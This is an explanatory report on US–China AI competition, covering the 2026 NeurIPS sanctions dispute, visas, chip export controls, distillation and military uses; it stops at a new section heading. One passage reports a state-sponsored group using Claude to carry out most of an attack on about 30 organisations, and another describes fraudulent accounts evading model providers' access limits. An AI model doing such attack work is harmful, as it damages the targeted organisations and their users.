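On 23 March the NeurIPS Foundation, which runs the conference from San Diego, announced in its handbook for authors and reviewers that it could not provide "services", including peer review and publication, to people representing sanctioned organisations, according to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). NeurIPS had never before explicitly tied submissions to sanctions. The handbook linked to a sanctions search tool run by the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), in which The Wire China found dozens of Chinese organisations, including the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk. The rule also seemed to cover their collaborators, so NeurIPS could have refused a California professor's paper if a co-author worked at Megvii.

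On 25 March the China Computer Federation (CCF), a national society for computer scientists, called on Chinese researchers not to submit papers to NeurIPS or review for it. Two Tencent researchers turned down senior roles at the conference, and Jiang Nan of the University of Illinois declined to review for the first time since 2020. *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (The Transmitter, 2026) reports that on 26 March Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore with no tie to any listed institution, announced that she would not review papers either.

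The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest professional body for scientists and engineers, joined in on Friday 27 March by withdrawing its funding for scholars who wanted to attend NeurIPS. It accused the conference of "injecting political hegemony into academic exchange" (translation from The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference*, 2026). CAST probably acted before NeurIPS apologised on X on 27 March, because Yicai Global (2026) reported the funding decision at 11:06 that morning, when it was still Thursday evening in San Diego.

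The foundation apologized on NeurIPS's *2026 Conference* page, blaming a miscommunication with its own lawyers. It said the linked tool covered far more restrictions than NeurIPS had to follow, and that it had never meant to exclude anyone it didn't have to. It replaced the link and rewrote the policy.

NeurIPS had good reason to act quickly. It depends on volunteers to review more than 20,000 submissions, and Chinese institutions supply a large share of both authors and reviewers. There was also a precedent from 2019, when the engineering society IEEE restricted Huawei researchers and then backed down after Chinese academics objected.

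### What American law required

The American government keeps several lists of foreign organisations, and each carries different penalties.

| List | Agency | What it restricts | Chinese examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) | Treasury | Almost all dealings with Americans | Some firms that traded with Iran or Russia |
| Chinese military-industrial companies | Treasury | American investment in their shares and bonds | Huawei, Megvii, SenseTime |
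| Entity List | Commerce | Exports of American goods, software and technology without a licence | Huawei, Beihang University, Harbin Institute of Technology |

The Treasury's tool searches the first two lists together. An author who searched for "Megvii" would get a match, but the relevant law restricts buying the company's shares, not reviewing its papers. The organisers later clarified that only the SDN list applied. Beihang and Harbin are on the third list, which the tool does not search, but NeurIPS had also mentioned "trade restrictions", so researchers at the two universities could reasonably think the restrictions applied to them.

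Even the narrower rule may go further than the law requires. In 2004 the Treasury reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get permission to edit papers from embargoed countries, which allowed IEEE to continue reviewing and copyediting work from Iran and Cuba. That decision concerned countries, so it doesn't settle what a conference may do for an organisation on the SDN list. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, told The Transmitter that NeurIPS should at least have said whether it had asked for an exemption.

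A later version of the *Main Track Handbook* (NeurIPS, 2026) reduced the section on eligibility to one line that refers readers to State Department guidelines, so authors must still work out for themselves whether they qualify. Some researchers want the NeurIPS foundation to move abroad, because it remains subject to American law even when it holds the conference in Sydney.

### What CAST kept in place

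CAST did not restore the funding after the apology, but its measures are narrower than many reports suggested. CAST announced in its *Statement* (2026) that it would take no more applications for money to attend NeurIPS 2026, and would spend the money on domestic conferences or on foreign ones that respect Chinese scholars' rights. It also stopped accepting NeurIPS 2026 papers as "representative achievements" in applications for projects that CAST itself funds. But it added that "CAST still recognizes the academic influence of such papers by Chinese scholars", provided that the relevant Chinese national societies evaluate them fairly.

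A Chinese professor can therefore still publish at NeurIPS, and the statement does not stop a university from counting the paper towards a promotion. But the CCF, presumably one of the societies that would judge the paper, had just told its members not to submit. Fear can also deter many researchers whom the formal rule does not stop. A former NeurIPS area chair (a senior reviewer) told The Wire China that many of his colleagues had decided to stay away because they feared a submission would look "politically incorrect" and damage their careers.

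The dispute also strengthened the case in China for conferences that are not subject to American law. CAST and other national bodies asked the organisers of domestic AI conferences how those conferences could become more competitive. Lijun Wu, a Chinese scientist on the NeurIPS organising committee, wrote that "we cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others."

### Whether the boycott changed behaviour

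Chinese researchers took part in large numbers at the other big AI conferences of 2026, but most of this evidence has little bearing on the boycott. ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, met in Rio de Janeiro in late April. Ling's *'Basically a Chinese racket'* reported an analysis of the 50 institutions with the most accepted papers, in which mainland China accounted for about 44% of the papers and the United States for about 32%. However, authors knew their results by 27 January, when MISC Lab, a Hong Kong laboratory, posted *Four papers accepted to ICLR 2026* (2026), so their submissions could not have been a reaction to the dispute in March.

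Attendance is a slightly better test because people could still cancel. ICLR's *2026 Fact Sheet* (2026) lists 1,804 participants from China, 18% of the total and second to the 2,375 from the United States. Chinese researchers clearly had not withdrawn from international conferences in general, but nobody had asked them to boycott ICLR.

The same timing problem applies to ICML, which met in July but took submissions in January. Of its 6,341 papers, 2,446 had a first author from a Chinese institution and 1,675 had one from an American institution, according to 网易's *ICML 2026全景报告* (2026). It was the first ICML at which China led. The United States still led among the 536 papers that reviewers selected as "spotlights", with 172 to China's 154.

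IJCAI, a general AI conference held in Bremen in August, offers an indirect test of the CCF's influence. The CCF ranks conferences, and Chinese universities use the ranks in promotions. It had lowered IJCAI from A to B, yet Chinese authors submitted more than 4,000 papers, over 60% of the total. 雷峰网's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局* concludes that people overestimate the power of these ranks. That may be right, although some authors may have submitted before they knew of the change, and a lower rank is a milder deterrent than a call for a boycott.

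The most direct evidence will come from NeurIPS itself, because its authors submitted in May. The conference opens on 6 December, so final attendance is not yet known. Paper counts may not show the boycott's effect clearly. If Chinese authors would normally write 40% of submissions and one in ten of them stayed away, their share would fall only to 37.5% (36 out of 96), a drop that the steady growth of Chinese research could easily hide. China had already overtaken the United States in papers at NeurIPS 2025, so a Chinese lead in 2026 would not prove that the boycott had failed.

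The boycott was not complete. Tie-Yan Liu, a prominent researcher who spent more than twenty years at Microsoft and now works at the Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing, is due to speak in Sydney on 8 December. According to 网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026), he will be the first serving scholar at a mainland Chinese university or institute to give an invited talk at the main venue. However, a well-established scientist has less to fear from CAST than a young lecturer does.

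### The China Initiative

NeurIPS reversed its policy within a week, but other American measures have affected researchers for years. The Justice Department started the China Initiative in November 2018 to prosecute economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors also used it against academics who had not disclosed Chinese jobs or grants, and several of those cases collapsed. They charged Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021 and dropped the charges a year later. The department ended the programme in February 2022 and conceded that it had created a perception of bias.

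The Initiative affected joint research through fear rather than legal limits, and fear is harder to measure than visa refusals. Yu Xie of Princeton University and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities around the time the programme ended. Of those surveyed, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Worried people may have been more willing to answer, so the true figures could be lower.

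Far fewer leading AI researchers have actually left. In a Carnegie study, Sheehan and Zhuang followed 100 top Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still in the United States in 2025. Most of the damage may therefore be to new partnerships and recruitment. Ren Mengye of New York University told The Wire China that people worry about even giving a talk at a Chinese university. He also said he saw "very few, if any" collaborations between the two countries, but WIRED's count of joint papers at NeurIPS shows that this is not true of the field as a whole.

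### Visas

In May 2020 President Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion", its policy of using civilian technology for the armed forces. President Biden kept the rule. In May 2025 the State Department announced that it would "aggressively" revoke the visas of Chinese students in critical fields, though Trump said a few months later that he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students.

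The number of Chinese students in the United States fell 29%, from about 372,000 in 2019–20 to about 266,000 in 2024–25, according to the Institute of International Education's annual count. These figures don't isolate the effect of visa rules, because the pandemic began in the same period, Chinese universities improved, and the count covers all subjects. Still, a computer science professor at a leading American public university told The Wire China that it had become very hard to find any applicant from Tsinghua or Peking University. Those universities train many of the people AI laboratories would most like to hire.

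Governments other than the United States also refuse visas. At IJCAI, China had more registered participants than any other country (669, two more than Germany), but a reporter from 雷峰网 saw far fewer Chinese faces in the hall than that. An Bo, a vice-chair of the programme committee, attributed much of the gap to strict officers at the German consulate in Guangzhou. Moving a conference out of the United States therefore makes attendance depend on another government's visa rules. NeurIPS has divided its 2026 meeting between Sydney, Paris and Atlanta, which should help authors who can get into one of the three countries.

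### The science agreement and China's travel limits

The United States and China signed a science and technology agreement in 1979. They renewed it in December 2024 for five years but limited it to basic research, and the American side said the agreement would not support work on critical and emerging technologies such as AI. The renewal also added terms on researchers' safety and data sharing.

Nobody has measured how the narrower agreement affects AI, but the effect is probably small. The agreement covers cooperation between government agencies, and university researchers can write papers together without it. The narrowing mainly hurts projects that need official support, such as a shared weather dataset, and even those remain possible if both governments class them as basic research.

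China also restricts its own researchers. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials reportedly feared that travellers would reveal secrets or that the American government would have them arrested. In March 2026, ThreatCluster's *China's AI Talent Exodus Sparks Boycott of US Conference Amid Sanctions Dispute* (2026) repeated reports that Beijing had stopped the founders of the AI start-up Manus from leaving the country, which complicated Meta's plan to buy the company. These reports concern a small number of commercially valuable people. A general ban seems unlikely, since ICLR had 1,804 participants from China, although some may have joined online.

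### Whether collaboration fell most in sensitive fields

*The Securitization of Science* (Wagner, 2026), a draft for a conference in Manchester, found that the share of China's scientific papers with foreign co-authors fell in every field from 2018 onwards. It fell by about 3 to 6 percentage points in computer science, engineering and other fields close to military technology, and by 8 to 24 points in fields such as psychology, nursing and dentistry. If research-security rules worked as governments intend, joint work should have fallen most in fields with military uses. Caroline Wagner, of Ohio State University, concludes that researchers kept their most valuable partnerships and let the less important ones go.

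The share of Chinese papers with foreign co-authors fell from 23% in 2018 to 18% in 2025, but as with joint American and Chinese papers, a falling share need not mean less collaboration. Wagner's totals imply that the number of Chinese papers with foreign co-authors rose 64%, from about 140,000 to 230,000. Their share fell because purely domestic papers grew faster, from 464,000 to 1.08 million.

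The comparison between fields may also be unreliable, because a change in percentage points depends on where a field started. If the foreign share drops from 20% to 15% in one field and from 50% to 40% in another, the second field has lost more points but a smaller fraction of its foreign share, a fifth rather than a quarter. The results also cover different periods, some ending in 2022 and others in 2025.

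More importantly, Wagner counts China's partners in all countries together. If a computer scientist in Shanghai replaced an American co-author with a British one, the American rules would have achieved their purpose, but the foreign share would stay the same. This has probably happened to some extent, since ASPI found that the American share of China's international collaborations has declined. The study is therefore good evidence that China's sensitive fields have not become isolated, but we can learn little from it about whether American policy reduced American involvement.

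Wagner also looked for signs that researchers had begun to describe their work in safer language. In a sample of Chinese computer science papers, "facial recognition" appeared in titles and abstracts from 2014–2017 but not in those from 2019–2023. Between the same periods, "jamming" became half as common in the Chinese papers, while its use rose nearly fivefold worldwide. But "drone" became seven times as common in the Chinese papers. Researchers trying to hide a military connection would be unlikely to write more about drones, so changing research topics may explain the pattern better. Wagner calls these results preliminary and does not claim that policy caused any of the changes.

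### The case for restrictions and their cost

The security argument is weakest for published work. A Huawei engineer can read every NeurIPS paper even if the conference refuses her submissions, so excluding her keeps no knowledge from Huawei, though it may keep Huawei's results from Americans. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, called the original policy "pointless and self-destructive".

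Restrictions are more useful where people learn things that papers leave out. A visiting student in an American laboratory sees unpublished results, hears which experiments failed and picks up practical skills. Some Chinese universities, including Beihang, do a great deal of research for China's armed forces, and a government has a legitimate interest in not training weapons engineers for them. Theft is also a danger. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI secrets while secretly working with Chinese start-ups. Prosecutors had charged him two years after the China Initiative ended, so they did not need a special programme to bring the case.

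American laboratories lose the most when a rule covers a whole nationality. If Sheehan and Zhuang's 100 researchers are a fair guide, keeping out a similar group to prevent 13 from leaving with what they had learned would also deprive those laboratories of the 87 who stayed. Students may return home more often than established researchers do, and a single departure could matter a great deal in weapons research. A rule aimed at particular institutions and projects avoids most of this loss. The 2020 visa order partly takes that form, but the State Department has not published its list of institutions, so a student in China cannot know before applying whether her university is on it.

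## Chips, computing power and the copying of models

A government can withhold chips more easily than published research, because each chip serves one laboratory at a time and few companies can make the best ones. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) adds that AI chips need a special high-bandwidth memory, which is also scarce. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan with machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Washington can therefore restrict the supply of chips by regulating a handful of companies in the United States and friendly countries, but it would have to watch many thousands of researchers to restrict the supply of ideas.

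### How the American controls grew

Most of the US export rules since October 2022 have closed a gap in earlier ones. The first rule required a licence for chips that were fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia then slowed the data links on its H800 but kept the arithmetic speed, so it could sell the chip in China without a licence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) ended this by dropping the test for data links. The main test is now total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. The H800 can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, far above the limit of 4,800. The 2023 package also required licences for sales to Chinese-owned companies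 outside China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance on 31 May 2026 to remind exporters of this requirement, which some seem to have overlooked.

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment, which made it harder for China to produce its own AI chips. The outgoing Biden administration then issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It warned companies the same day that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American law, according to *BIS to rescind rule on export controls for AI chips*.

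Chinese companies could still rent restricted chips in other countries. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 restricts this, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP in total to companies based in China or certain other countries. About 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips would reach that limit. Data centres that already exceed it have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access.

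The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights. The American government therefore restricts the hardware that runs models more tightly than the models themselves.

### Which chips China may buy

Nvidia may now apply to sell its H200 chip in China, but approval is not guaranteed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, moved chips of this class from a presumption of denial, under which the agency normally refuses applications, to case-by-case review. A chip qualifies for this review if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

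| Chip | TPP | Memory speed (GB a second) | Licence for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumed denied |

The exporter must show that its Chinese sales will not delay American orders. Its total shipments of the product to China may not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States, so a million H200s shipped to American customers would allow up to 500,000 for China. This also rules out any chip made only for the Chinese market, since it would have no American shipments to count against. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment. The Chinese buyer must screen the people who will use the chips remotely, and military users remain excluded.

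President Trump also said the United States would receive 25% of the proceeds. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that higher tariffs on the same class of chip accompanied the rule. The chips have to enter the United States for testing, so the government can collect its share as an import tariff.

The easier treatment applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. A Chinese company therefore has a better chance of getting H200s in Shanghai than at its branch in Singapore, where it still faces a presumption of denial.

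### China's countermeasures

The Chinese government has responded mainly by restricting exports of raw materials. On 3 December 2024, the day after the US government announced its controls on memory and equipment, China's Ministry of Commerce banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Chipmakers and weapons manufacturers use these materials. The ministry later suspended the ban until 27 November 2026.

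The two governments clashed again in the autumn of 2025. On 29 September the American government extended its Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organisations. Ten days later, in Announcement No. 61, the Chinese ministry claimed authority over foreign-made goods containing even small amounts of certain Chinese rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets. It promised case-by-case review for materials used to make advanced chips or to develop AI with potential military uses. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, the United States suspended its rule until 9 November 2026, under a notice in the Federal Register (2025), and China suspended its rule until 10 November 2026. The quick truce suggests that each government believed the other could do real damage.

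China has also discouraged purchases that the United States allows. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes how the American government stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for China, in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later. Chinese regulators then questioned Nvidia about possible security flaws in the H20 and pressed companies to buy Chinese chips instead.

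### Whether the controls work

Chinese developers have said they are short of computing power. In December 2025, DeepSeek acknowledged in its technical report on V3.2 that the model knew less about the world than leading closed models because it had been trained with less computing power. A month later Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen, said that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount to research. Companies trying to impress customers have little reason to advertise a weakness, though a chip shortage may also be a convenient excuse.

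Chinese chipmakers have not filled the gap. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, about 3% of the number Kahl expected Nvidia to ship. Output has probably grown since, but a large difference remains. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, which runs on its Ascend chips, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

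Smuggling has weakened the controls. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (*The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, 2026). Three days earlier, Nvidia had announced that companies renting out its chips would have to verify their users' identities and locations (*Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings*, 2026).

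The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is around a million chips of the H100's generation. This is a large number for a Chinese laboratory but modest by American standards. Epoch AI estimates Broadcom's shipments of the TPU, the AI chip it makes with Google, at the equivalent of two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

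Renting computing power mattered as well. SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the November rule. It expects Chinese laboratories to respond by training their models at home and running them for customers abroad.

The controls have therefore reduced China's computing power much more clearly than the quality of its best models, which are only months behind. Nobody knows how good those models would have been with unlimited chips, so the small gap does not prove that the controls failed.

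### Whether methods or chips matter more

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms had been the main cause of the growth in models' capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and outsiders had typically overestimated the figure.

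An H200 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a common training format, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At the lower rate, 10²⁶ operations would take about 32,000 of the chips 90 days. If SemiAnalysis is even roughly right, Chinese companies could do that with chips already in the country. The abandoned control on model weights would also not have covered most of these Claude models, because it applied only to models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more.

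In *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called Kaplan's figures bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters of chips. Vladimir Nesov replied that Kaplan had described most Claude models, not all, and that the strongest probably used more.

Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives an example from Kaplan's data of progress that came mostly from training after pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index.

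Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly better methods reduce the computing a model needs. They combined results from 38 tests to give each of 179 models a single capability score, C, and related it to the number of training operations, F:

C = k ln F + b

Here k is how much capability rises with computing, and b is the quality of the methods. To separate the two, the study measured k within three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in the same family share methods and data, so differences in their scores should come mainly from computing. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing needed to reach a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

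That figure is very uncertain. The Llama 2 family gives a factor of about four and Llama 3.1 about 20, and the full range runs from one (no improvement) to 50. The method also assumes that new algorithms help equally at every scale.

Suppose a Chinese developer has a seventh of an American competitor's computing power for training, which is the ratio between the two countries in Kahl's estimates. If it gets every new method immediately and efficiency improves sixfold a year, it will match a given American model after ln 7 / ln 6 years, or about 13 months. It would take about 17 months if efficiency improved fourfold a year, and about eight months if it improved twentyfold. The actual gap is shorter, at three to five months. This may be because Chinese developers concentrate their chips on a few large training runs, have better methods of their own, or learn from American models directly.

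In training, secrecy could therefore matter more than a large advantage in chips. If an American company kept its new training methods secret for a year, a rival would need about six times as much computing power to match it. But companies rarely keep a method secret for that long.

Chips matter more for discovering the next method, since researchers must test their ideas by training models. Kaplan calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models progress as proportional to L^0.55 × K^0.45, where L is research labour and K is the computing available for experiments. In this model, a country with the same amount of labour as its rival but a seventh of the computing would progress at (1/7)^0.45, or about 42%, of the rival's pace. It would need nearly five times as much labour to keep up. AI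 can supply some of that labour, but it also needs chips to run.

Using someone else's method can also require a lot of computing power. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses improvements that help little in small training runs and a great deal in large ones. In its hypothetical example, the same design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A laboratory with few chips could read about such a design the day it was published and still gain much less from it than a laboratory with many.

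Some of the most valuable knowledge may concern data, which companies disclose less readily than model designs. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using each combination of yearly designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The combined gain was about 44 times, or 1.9 times a year, well below Ho and colleagues' sixfold estimate. The difference is unsurprising because the largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of 10²⁶, and the experiment left out the later stages of training.

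An advantage in chips can last much longer than one from a secret method, because factories take years to build. A country short of chips can still follow closely by using other people's discoveries, but it will find it harder to take the lead.

### The case for and against the controls

The best argument for the controls is that computing power is the part of AI where the United States has a large lead it can defend. Even if Chinese developers learn every American method, with less computing power they can run fewer experiments, serve fewer customers and operate fewer AI agents at once.

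The best argument against U.S. export controls is that they give Chinese chipmakers customers they could not otherwise have won from Nvidia. Castellano (2026) makes this argument in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*. He writes for investors, who stand to lose money from the controls, but his point is serious. A programmer who learns to use Huawei's chips may not return to Nvidia's, and Huawei can spend its new income on better chips. The United States would then lose the sales and could no longer threaten to stop them.

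The effect of selling American chips to China depends on whether demand or manufacturing limits Chinese output. Suppose Chinese factories can make one million chips a year and Chinese companies want three million. Selling them a million Nvidia chips doubles China's supply without reducing Huawei's sales. If the factories could make all three million, the American chips would mostly replace Chinese ones. China currently seems closer to the first situation, since its companies have to divide scarce computing power between their best models and their customers.

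Export controls encourage investment in new Chinese factories, but the Chinese government wants those factories anyway and has steered buyers towards domestic chips even when Washington allowed sales. The case for the controls is therefore fairly strong for the next few years. It will weaken as Chinese production grows, and the harm from China's restrictions on minerals already counts against it.

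### How distillation works

A laboratory can also benefit from another company's chips without buying or renting them. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. When the teacher is a closed model, the process usually goes like this:

1. The developer collects questions on the skills it wants, such as programming.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, with the teacher's working if possible.
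3. It discards bad answers, for example by running the code to see whether it works.
4. It trains the student to reproduce the remaining answers one token at a time.

The last step lowers the student's loss, which is calculated as in pretraining but on the teacher's answers. If the student gives a probability of 0.2 to the token the teacher wrote, the loss for that token is −ln 0.2, or 1.61. When training raises the probability to 0.8, the loss falls to 0.22. A developer that has the teacher's weights can also train the student to copy the probabilities of all the tokens the teacher might have written, which provides more information per answer.

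Training a model on a stronger model's answers can improve it greatly. In its paper on R1, DeepSeek described training an open Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by R1. The resulting model solved 72.6% of the problems on a difficult American school mathematics contest. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained through long trial and error, without R1's examples, solved 47.0%. Nobody objected to this use of R1 because DeepSeek owned it.

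### The accusations against Chinese laboratories

In January 2025, days after R1 appeared, OpenAI said it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled" its models. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its outputs to build competing models. In February 2026, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that users of accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had found ways around its restrictions, including using intermediaries to hide where requests came from.

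Anthropic published more detailed accusations later that month. It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic does not sell in China. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In some requests, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would be useful for training a reasoning model. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within a day.

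Anthropic identified the companies from internet addresses and other account records, which outsiders cannot check. It also argued that distillation on this scale needs advanced chips and so strengthens the case for export controls, a policy it already supported.

DeepSeek had answered the earlier charge in September 2025, during the review of its R1 paper for *Nature*. Its researchers said R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but accepted that the underlying model had trained on web pages, some containing text by other companies' AI. This would explain some resemblance to ChatGPT but does not answer OpenAI's later claims about employees' accounts. Others accuse the American companies of hypocrisy, since they trained their models on other people's writing without permission. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had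 downloaded from pirate libraries.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic measured how much the Chinese models had improved. If each of the 16 million exchanges produced 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion, about a thousandth of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. Distillation on that scale could not replace pretraining, but it could still matter a great deal in the later stages of training, as DeepSeek's own experiment with 800,000 examples demonstrates. Anthropic attributed fewer than a fifth that many exchanges to DeepSeek, so its evidence that DeepSeek depended on Claude is much weaker than its evidence against MiniMax and Moonshot.

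### Why distillation differs from reading a paper

Researchers who publish a method choose to share it with everyone, but readers must supply the data and computing power to use it. A developer that distils a closed model trains a new one on the closed model's outputs, often against the owner's wishes. The developer does not learn how the original was built, but the new model gains some of the benefit of the original's training. Ho and colleagues therefore left distilled models out of their efficiency estimate, because counting only the new model's own training would make its methods look better than they were.

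A company can block a distiller's accounts, which gives it more control than it has over a paper that people have already read. It cannot prevent distillation completely, because every answer it sells could be used to train another model, whether or not its methods are secret.

Whether a company may distil a model, that is, train its own model on the other's answers, depends more on the owner's permission than on the technique. DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that explicitly allows distillation, so an American company may legally train its models on R1's answers. OpenAI forbids DeepSeek to do the same with OpenAI's models.

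## Military use, cyberattack and code-breaking

Rivalry between the United States and China is likely to be strongest in military AI. Governments guard it more closely than most companies guard their products, because an army may lose a battle if its opponent learns how its targeting software works. A company loses sales when a rival distils its model, but it can go on trading with that rival.

A military advantage is relative to a particular opponent. If both armies halve the time they need to find and strike a target, neither gains on the other, and both may be in more danger. Secrecy also protects a military advantage, because a way into an enemy's network stops working once the enemy finds the hole and closes it. Neither government can easily check whether the other is keeping to a limit, so each has reason to prepare for the other to break it.

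### Targeting, autonomous weapons and open models

The American armed forces use the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, for command and targeting. It puts satellite images, drone video and other reports on one map, marks possible targets and helps officers match them to weapons. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that its algorithms had helped narrow down targets for more than 85 American air strikes in the Middle East that month. In 2025 the Pentagon raised the limit on Palantir's contract, which runs until 2029, to almost $1.3 billion. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, reported that about 20 people in an army corps using Maven could do the targeting work that had taken more than 2,000 in the Iraq war.

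China's armed forces have turned to DeepSeek. A Reuters review of Chinese research papers, patents and purchasing records, published in October 2025, found about a dozen military tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek's models and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. The state arms maker Norinco had shown the P60, a vehicle that used DeepSeek and could carry out combat-support tasks by itself at up to 50 kilometres an hour. Researchers in Xi'an said their DeepSeek-based planning system could assess 10,000 battlefield situations in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours.

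The American evidence is stronger because Maven has helped choose targets in real strikes. A tender shows only that an army wants to buy something, and Norinco and the Xi'an researchers were describing their own work. Reuters could not establish which of the Chinese systems were in service.

Chinese military researchers have also used an American open model. In 2024 Reuters reported on a paper by a group that included members of the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body. The group had used about 100,000 records of military dialogue to adapt Meta's Llama into ChatBIT, a program for gathering and analysing intelligence. Meta's licence forbade military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce it. Within days of the report, Meta gave American defence agencies and their contractors permission to use Llama.

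The American and Chinese armed forces can start from the same published models, including each other's. Chinese military institutes have adapted open models and tried to buy systems based on them, but nobody has shown publicly that an open model gave either side an advantage in combat. Such an advantage would more likely come from what neither side publishes, such as recordings from its own sensors and experience of connecting models to real weapons.

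### Cyber operations

A closed model's owner can see some of what attackers do with it. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, by Anthropic's estimate, and people stepped in only for the main decisions. Anthropic noticed the activity and closed the accounts. If the attackers had run an open model on their own computers, its developer would not have seen what they were doing.

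AI has since become much better at finding flaws in software. In June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned of AI-powered attacks on advanced systems. "The timeline is not years, it is months," the agencies said in a statement quoted in NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*.

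Governments fear these abilities in others but also want them for themselves. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, lists uses of AI that are threatening in hostile hands, such as attacks through previously unknown software flaws and the recruitment of spies by highly persuasive systems. He thinks neither country is likely to give up its own ability to do these things. That seems right, because spying is useful even in peacetime. A government that gave it up would lose that benefit every day, whereas it might lose little by accepting a ban on a weapon it hoped never to use.

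### What the two governments have agreed

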